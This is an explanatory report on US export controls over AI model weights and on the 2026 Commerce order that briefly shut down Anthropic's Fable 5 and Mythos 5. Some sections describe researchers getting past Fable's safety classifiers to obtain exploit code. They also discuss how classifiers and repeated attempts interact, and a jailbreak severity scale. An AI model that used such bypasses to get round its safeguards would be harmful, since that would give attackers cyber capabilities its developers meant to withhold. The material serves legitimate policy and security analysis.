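### Weights trained in other countries

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to goods made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. This rule treated a foreign data center as a manufacturing plant and its chips as major components of the plant. If the chips were subject to the EAR, so were any weights made there that met the description in 4E091, and the weights remained so even after further training on other chips.

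Suppose a French company trained a closed model in France with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips. It would have needed a US license to send the weights to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have presumed denial.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) called the scope of this provision "breathtaking". So many advanced chips depend on American technology that few closed models above the threshold would have fallen outside it. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce the provision, since foreign developers might not know that BIS claimed authority over their models or might refuse to accept that claim.

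BIS had some indirect means of enforcement through its control of chips. A buyer in a favored country that wanted advanced chips without a license had to certify that it would not rent them out to train 4E091 models for companies from elsewhere. BIS also warned cloud providers that training such a model in the United States for a foreign-owned customer was a "red flag", because the customer might send the finished weights to its parent company. These measures might have worked on companies that wanted more American chips, but developers that already had enough had less reason to cooperate.

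### Hosted access stayed open

The rule did not cover ordinary use of a model on a company's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it imposed "no new restrictions" on access through apps and programming interfaces, and presented this access as the way for people around the world to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed protected. For example, a ministry in Warsaw that could not receive the weights could still pay to use the model.

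The rule also let operators of approved foreign data centers offer access to models through a programming interface and rent out computing power for running models. BIS would forbid these activities only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

By contrast, the June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted foreign customers' use of two models even though Anthropic kept the weights.

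### Objections from companies and allies

Allied governments had reason to resent the list of favored places. Gibson Dunn noted that it left out some members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore. In the firm's view, US officials believed that none of the omitted countries had yet adopted strict enough controls on AI chips and computing power.

BIS's general answer was that sending weights abroad always adds some risk of theft, even when they go to a trustworthy company in an allied country, and that foreign customers could still use hosted models. Hosted models are enough for a customer who only wants the output, but not for a government that wants to run a model on its own machines so that no foreign company or government can switch it off. Such a government could apply for a license, but BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

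Companies risked losing foreign customers to competitors abroad, as critics of the encryption controls had warned in the 1990s. BIS could answer this objection better than officials could in the 1990s, because a foreign competitor would need thousands of advanced chips, which the rule also restricted. BIS had also exempted closed models that were no better than those anyone could download. But this answer depended on the chip controls working and on open-weight developers staying behind closed ones.

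The rule was also hard to comply with. Perkins Coie wrote that it contained "arguably the most complex export controls and license exceptions ever promulgated by BIS". A developer had to track its training operations, the origin of its synthetic data, the state of the best open model and the ownership of each recipient.

Officials disagreed about the controls' effect on innovation. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that they would "not stifle innovation". Four months later, under President Trump, the Commerce Department said it was rescinding them partly because they would stifle innovation.

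The weight controls were probably not the main cause of the protests. No existing model met the threshold, and the leading developers rarely gave customers their weights and could still sell hosted access. The chip controls, by contrast, would have affected sales and data center plans almost immediately. The rule's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a control on weights alone could have survived.

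### Non-enforcement in 2025 and repeal in 2026

In January 2025, Gibson Dunn expected the Trump administration to keep enough of the framework to justify companies starting to prepare for it. Instead, BIS announced in May that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements due to begin on May 15, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule.

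The rule had drawn 67 public comments by mid-May, according to its Federal Register entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The government's regulatory agenda for that year already listed the rulemaking under a new title beginning with "Rescinding".

The formal repeal took another 18 months. Until then, a company that exported weights without a license could rely on the May announcement but not on the text of the law. The delay also caused confusion about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted that parts of the 2025 rule had repeated or reinforced earlier BIS guidance, and companies could not tell whether those parts still applied.

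On November 19, 2026, BIS removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the rule. BIS kept an exception for companies that make and store chips, and it kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. In the same document, it restricted the supply of chips to data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. The new rule, like the one it replaced, took effect before the public had commented. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

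The repeal of 4E091 ended the worldwide license requirement for weights and the storage conditions tied to it. It also ended the rule's claim over foreign-trained weights, which had applied only to items described in 4E091. A French developer's weights may still fall under the EAR for other reasons, for instance if they contain enough controlled US content, but training on American chips no longer makes them subject to it under the 2025 rule.

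The repeal did not change ECRA, the statute that authorized the rule. Under ECRA, BIS can still add items to the control list and require licenses for them without first asking for comments, so it could restore an entry for model weights as quickly as it created the old one.

Unpublished weights that are in the United States or of US origin also remain subject to the EAR. Unless another entry on the control list describes them, they are now EAR99 items, which mostly need no license. BIS can still block an export because of who will receive the weights or what they will be used for, and it can send an is-informed letter to a single developer. Such a letter does not have to include a computing threshold, an exemption for weaker models or an exception for allied companies.

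The repeal also removed the only entry on the control list that expressly classed model weights as technology. To treat a foreign engineer's access to weights as a deemed export, BIS now has to argue from the general definitions of technology and source code.

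## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a single letter on June 12, 2026, five months before it repealed the rule on model weights. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. By the end of the evening on June 12, no customer anywhere could use either one. The government did not publish its technical evidence, so outsiders have had to judge the decision from Anthropic's statements, anonymous remarks by officials, and the opinions of security experts, most of whom had not seen the evidence either.

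### One underlying model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. It gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, a program in which trusted partners use Anthropic's best models to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

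Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of a dangerous cybersecurity task. When a classifier found one, Fable did not answer, and the request went to Opus, a less capable Anthropic model. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that early data showed this happening in at most 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it called a "safety margin". A user who got past a classifier might therefore get only a harmless answer.

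Both products are easy to confuse with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April. Herrera and Nolan (2026) explain in *The week that changed AI* that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software that experts had studied for decades and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic first gave it to 12 US technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more US software companies. Later it sent the government a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, which officials approved. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. News reports suggested that the company was SK Telecom, which denied having such ties.

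Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview within Glasswing, according to the news site ForkLog, and some accounts confuse the two. For example, The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* says the dispute over the extra organizations was about Mythos 5. But Anthropic expanded the program on June 2, according to the same newspaper's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. That was a week before Mythos 5 came out, so the access that worried officials was almost certainly to Mythos Preview, the April model.

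### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

The immediate cause of the order was a warning from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its launch, found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. It is unclear who initiated the tests, though a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

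On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy did so that day. Herrera and Nolan report that he also expressed concern about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

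The table sets out what the two sides say happened on Friday, June 12.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials talk with Anthropic for hours, trying to get it to withdraw the model | An administration official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | Officials call Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" | A source at Anthropic, to Axios |
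| 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |

The 90-minute deadline seems to have applied to the telephone demand. Some later accounts, such as Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky*, say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter. But the letter took effect immediately, and if the call came at 1 p.m., the deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. The 90-minute figure comes mainly from people on Anthropic's side.

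President Trump approved the restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required a license for Anthropic to export, reexport or transfer either model to any other country, or to a "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic read the letter as requiring a license to serve a bank in Toronto or a German student in Chicago, and to let its own foreign engineers use the models.

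Anthropic and most news outlets used the term "foreign nationals", and some reports said only US citizens could keep access. The letter used the narrower term "foreign person", which excludes lawful permanent residents, so a green card holder could have used the models without a license.

The letter imposed a license requirement until further notice, not a formal ban, and explained how to apply. But Lutnick relied on the section of the EAR about military intelligence, under which BIS presumes it will deny an application, so Anthropic had little reason to expect a license soon. The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

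The only reason Lutnick gave was an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services would use or obtain the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the officials were concerned about China, Russia and other countries. Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity or give facts to show why the risk was unacceptable. He also invoked the power in ECRA to control emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

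The order covered far more people than the stated risk would suggest, since it applied equally to a hospital in Manchester and a Russian intelligence service. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that export controls are meant for defined end uses, such as developing a weapon, and are a poor tool for cutting off a whole class of users from a service already in operation. Officials could reply that an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. This concern is reasonable, but the intelligence service could also use an American front company, which the order would not have covered.

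Lawyers also disputed whether the export rules apply to hosted access at all.

### Why Americans lost access too

An export license requirement does not apply to an American using a model at home. But to keep serving Americans, Anthropic had to know which users were American, and it wrote that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic already blocked access from China, but a user's location is weak evidence of nationality. An internet address in Chicago could belong to an American, a German student or a visiting Brazilian engineer. A US payment card or phone number doesn't prove nationality either. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not have verified the nationality of that many users in one evening.

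Business customers made the problem harder because a company using Fable through the API might have foreign employees, or might build Fable's answers into a product with foreign users, and Anthropic would not necessarily know. Anthropic also offered the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Mythos 5 had a small number of vetted users, so checking them would have been easier, but each organization would still have had to sort its security staff by nationality before anyone could use the model again. Facing possible criminal penalties and no transition period, Anthropic chose to switch off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

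The shutdown withdrew both models, as officials had asked by telephone that afternoon. It also created a problem inside Anthropic, where many employees are foreign-born. Those who counted as foreign persons could no longer use the models, even to work on the safeguards that officials wanted fixed.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon did not publish its researchers' report, so descriptions of it come mostly from Anthropic and one outside expert Anthropic showed it to. By their account, the researchers gave Fable code with known or deliberately planted flaws and found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards. Fable identified several of the flaws and, in one case, also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

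Security professionals call such a demonstration a proof of concept. It can help an attacker break into a system, but defenders also use it to confirm that a flaw is real and that a fix works. In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that Fable could not search all of Linux, a very large operating system, for security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim it could.

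Officials described a much more serious problem. They said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber abilities, according to Herrera and Nolan, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that it gave access to all of Mythos 5's cyber abilities. If so, anyone with a Fable subscription could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

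Anthropic's first account was incomplete. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described the result as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not mention the proof of concept until June 30. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and said it had reviewed a report that it "believed" to be the basis for the order.

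### Tests on other models

If weaker models can do the same work, removing Fable from the market does little to stop an attacker. Anthropic therefore gave other models the tasks from the Amazon report and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5*.

| Task | Other models that succeeded, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identify the same vulnerabilities | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 |
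| Produce the same proof of concept | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, as well as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass. In its view, the researchers had reached only Fable's safety margin. The company distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviors. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

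These results are good evidence that the outputs in the report added little to what attackers already had. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because a bypass that researchers tried on easy flaws might also work on harder ones. Ruling that out would require using the same technique on tasks that only Mythos can do, and Anthropic did not report such a test. Anthropic did the testing itself and had a strong interest in the outcome, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion.

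Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined Fable's original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

### The security professionals' objections

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, was the outside expert who read the report. She had helped create the Pentagon's program that rewards people for reporting security flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had made the kind of requests that defenders make every day, and that Anthropic could not block such requests without making the model worse at repairing software.

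Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the report, so she was not an independent referee. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration responded by casting her as a "radical Democrat", which does not address her technical argument.

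On June 14, Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to reverse the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 two days later. The signers included the chief executive of the security company Sophos, a security researcher at Nvidia, and executives at Adobe and Zoom. They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers could get similar help from GPT-5.5, older Claude models or Kimi. They also wrote that security professionals had joked about Fable's strict safeguards on launch day.

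Luta Security acknowledges that most of the signers had not read the Amazon report, so the letter adds little about what the researchers found. It does show what working defenders thought such models were good for. They were well placed to know, though many also had a professional interest in keeping the tools.

### The charge of recklessness

Officials complained about Anthropic's conduct at least as much as about the flaw. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw had led to the controls. By this account, Anthropic dismissed the first warnings and told officials that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unavailable. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

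David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's case in a post on June 13. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly secondhand.

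People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say it asked what the threat was and officials would not give details. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei argued on the telephone that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic kept the models running until the letter came. A request for details could easily have looked like a refusal to an official who wanted the models down within 90 minutes. The demand for a fix was also hard to meet in full, because Anthropic and many security experts believe no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

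Administration officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" an executive order that Trump had signed on June 2, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials had told the company that Fable would be the order's first test case, Fox Business reported. But the order only directed agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release by August 1, so it is hard to see what duty Anthropic could have broken in the second week of June.

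Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. One source close to the company said the government had explicitly approved the release, while another said only that it had not objected. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a document that shows which account is correct.

Fox Business reported that five companies besides Amazon found the workaround while testing the release. However, the news reports do not name these companies, and Axios says only that at least five others called officials, not that they had tested the model.

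Members of Congress also had trouble getting the evidence. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the department's technical evaluations, legal authorities and review process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In an August letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators still called the original security concern "undisclosed".

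### Earlier suspicions about China

Officials had considered export controls on Anthropic before Amazon's warning. They threatened to impose them in late May or early June, after learning that the foreign telecommunications company had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the threat was not needed to make Anthropic revoke the access. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

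This earlier concern fits the letter's language about military intelligence better than Amazon's findings do. It also makes Amazon's call look less decisive, which may suit Amazon. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, which disclosed this in its anonymously sourced story.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one source who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Nobody has published evidence for this. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

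### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some critics suspected that the order was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in 2026. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American business. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

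The background makes retaliation plausible. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of seeking regulation for its own advantage. After the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had wanted to give the company a chance now felt betrayed. The order also singled out Anthropic, although Jassy had warned Bessent about all developers and the results in Amazon's report were apparently easy to reproduce elsewhere. Officials said they did so because no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos. That would justify treating Mythos 5 differently, but it would justify restricting Fable only if the bypass gave users access to Mythos-level abilities.

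Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Their denials are weak evidence, since they would have denied it either way, but other evidence supports them. Relations had improved by the spring, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about Mythos and the administration approved the list of 111 organizations. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which stood to lose money if the company suffered. Officials had also been worried about the Korean company before Fable was released to the public.

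A commenter on the online post *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* suggested that if the administration were acting on a grudge, it would leave other developers more or less alone. Two weeks after the order, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This counts against the idea that officials cared only about punishing Anthropic, but it is not conclusive. OpenAI limited its release after talks with the government and did not have to withdraw a product already in use, and by then officials had been publicly criticized for treating one company differently.

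The evidence best supports a mixed explanation. Officials probably feared what Mythos-class models could do, and had begun to worry before Amazon called. The earlier quarrels may have made them less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances and quicker to choose a severe measure. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said at the time that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

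## How the order against Anthropic was eased and lifted

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. On June 26, 2026, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of American institutions, and on June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 and made promises about its later models, but neither side published the full terms.

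### Two weeks of talks

The day after the order, Anthropic sent Nicholas Carlini, Logan Graham and Dave Orr, some of its top security staff, to Washington to speak with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to *Anthropic Races To Defuse Trump's Fable 5 U.S. Export Curbs* (2026). David Sacks, the outside adviser who had defended the order, wrote that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved".

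Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the weekend calling officials but did not change their minds. Dawn reported that technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday, however, the two sides were at an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Officials wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States, and press accounts said they were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. This standard seems to have been the main obstacle. Anthropic considered such safeguards impossible, but it could offer to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found and to help write a method for judging which future bypasses were dangerous. By June 18 the two sides were working on such a deal, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

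Anthropic also changed its negotiator. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, held several hours-long calls with Lutnick and Cairncross, according to *Trump administration officials meet with Anthropic to negotiate AI export restrictions* (Haslett and Cai). He later met Lutnick in person. People familiar with the talks said that Amodei's hands-off role reduced friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Lutnick had addressed the original order to Amodei but addressed both later letters to Brown.

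Commerce had the stronger position. It could keep the license requirement in place indefinitely, refuse any license, and seek criminal penalties if Anthropic served foreign users without one. It could also offer to lift the restrictions, and officials told Anthropic they would do so once it had dealt with their security concerns.

Anthropic had some bargaining power too, because the order had taken a defensive tool away from American companies and agencies. The loss of the tool gave Anthropic less leverage than it might have, since some early partners, including the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The government also had its own use for Anthropic's help. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions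 reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

### Why Anthropic did not sue

Anthropic had a plausible legal case. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Commerce was relying on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. Anthropic had also shown that it was willing to sue the government. It was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

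The Pentagon case also shows why a lawsuit was unattractive in June. The Pentagon applied the label in March, and a federal judge did not strike it down until August, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). A separate case over a similar label under another statute continued afterward. Anthropic could have asked a court to suspend the export order sooner, but a judge might have hesitated to override a claimed threat from foreign intelligence services, especially when the evidence was secret. ECRA also exempts actions taken under it from the general law on judicial review of federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had fewer arguments to make.

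Delay hurt Anthropic because it was competing with OpenAI to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. The risk that officials might switch off the company's models again could also have hindered it. A court victory would have done little to reduce that risk, since Commerce could have written another letter on different grounds.

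These are inferences from Anthropic's position, not reasons it gave. The decision left other developers without a court ruling on whether Commerce could treat access to a hosted model as an export.

### The letter of June 26

In his second letter, Lutnick removed the license requirement for giving Mythos 5 to the entities named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Semafor, the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies.

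The permission was usable because it covered foreign employees. A bank listed in the annex could now give its whole security team access to the model without sorting staff by nationality.

Fable 5 stayed under export controls, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Officials feared that members of the public would get past Fable's safeguards, whereas Anthropic had already vetted the institutions using Mythos 5. Those institutions didn't need a jailbreak, and officials could check every name. But the letter's wording also meant that Anthropic's foreign engineers could again use Mythos 5 and still needed a license for Fable 5, even though it was the same underlying model with stronger protections.

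Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He added that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had decided suitable safeguards were in place. He did not explain what had changed since June 12, and Wingrove and Metz wrote the next day that it was unclear what steps Anthropic had taken.

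He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The remaining requirements were to stay in effect "until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). An institution that began to depend on Mythos 5 could therefore lose access to it through no fault of its own.

### The letter of June 30

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models and every recipient. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

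Lutnick based the decision partly on three promises from Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The list was not complete, since Lutnick introduced it with "Among other things", according to *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026).

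He again kept the power to restore the controls. In the June 26 letter, he had said he might adjust the requirements if circumstances changed. This time he added a second ground, "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis of the letter by the law firm Spencer Fane.

Anthropic published a longer set of commitments the same day. The table matches them with Lutnick's three conditions.

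| Condition in the June 30 letter | What Anthropic publicly promised |
|---|---|
| Look for and deal with security risks | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and let the government test the new safeguards built in response |
| Cooperate on protocols and standards for current and future models | Give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards; work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all leading developers |
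| Report malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse; show them reports on threats before publication; join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| None of the three | Set up teams for joint research with the government and give it a "significant" amount of computing power for tests and research |

Anthropic's version is more specific about methods than Lutnick's, but it does not specify how many weeks of early access or how much computing power officials will get. It promises early access only to models that "materially advance" the state of the art in sensitive areas, which leaves room for disagreement about whether a modest upgrade qualifies.

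### The new filter and CAISI's verdict

The technical part of the settlement was narrow. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest Fable might give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to a single technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable would resist a different one. Even with that technique, a user can try more than once. If 1 percent of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, repeated attempts are not independent, and they give Anthropic more chances to notice the user and close the account.

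When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced Amazon's results in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the classifier did very little to limit attackers.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who asked Fable why a login page crashed, for example, might get an answer from the weaker model instead.

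According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers also tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", as they had the old ones. If so, their assessment does not explain why Commerce restricted Fable with the old safeguards and released it with the new ones.

The NSA had reached a more worrying conclusion before the order. When White House officials asked it to help review Amazon's finding, it replied that users could indeed remove Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The two conclusions are compatible, since the NSA apparently considered only whether a bypass was possible. To decide whether to withdraw a model, officials also needed to know how much a bypass would help an attacker, and they had no agreed way to measure that.

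### A scale for jailbreaks

After Fable returned, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four scores, which it calls axes.

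| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same thing | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
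| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by a vast number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose an attacker had used a jailbreak to get an AI model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. The jailbreak would have scored high on capability gain because it would have given the attacker a way into many systems that defenders did not know they had to protect.

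Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to make a present-day model find the same flaw. Every security scanner already detects that flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker no new capability and is rated CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing as in the first case.

Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 on this scale if Anthropic's tests of other models were right, and much higher if officials were right that the bypass opened up all of Mythos 5's cyber abilities. The scale would not have settled that disagreement, but both sides would have seen from it that they needed to test the same technique on harder tasks, which Anthropic's results did not cover.

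Anthropic's guidelines complicate its description of the finding as minor. They allow Fable to find many flaws that other models can find, but class exploit development as high-risk work that Fable should block. The proof of concept in Amazon's report was far from a finished weapon, but it was closer to exploit development than a list of known bugs would be.

Measuring danger against other available models also has a weakness. As all the leading models improve, a jailbreak of any one of them adds less to what attackers can already do, so its score falls even if attackers as a group are becoming more dangerous. Each developer could truthfully say that its competitors' models offer attackers similar help. The measure is still useful for deciding whether to withdraw one product, but less useful for judging whether the whole industry is releasing models that are too capable.

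The draft also gives the government no fixed role, since no level on the scale requires Commerce to act or prevents it from acting. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, and it promised to start fixing the most severe cases immediately. It set up a team to watch for reports at all hours and a program for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

### What each side got

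The government gained earlier and fuller information about Anthropic's models, help with its own research, and a filter it could present as a fix. It also showed every other developer that it could get a product off the market within a day. Commerce gave up a restriction that was hurting American users and might have been hard to defend in court.

Anthropic could offer both products again. Bove describes the result as close to the situation before the order, with Mythos available to selected partners and Fable to everyone else.

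It is hard to tell how much Anthropic conceded, because it had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. It says its commitments combine that work with new proposals, but does not specify which are new. The promises of computing power, dedicated teams and a larger early-access program appear to go furthest beyond what it did before. Anthropic says officials tested Fable's safeguards before its launch, so government testing of safeguards was not new. Anthropic already wanted a common industry standard because one would also bind its competitors, and in the same announcement it called for regulation that applied equally to all leading developers.

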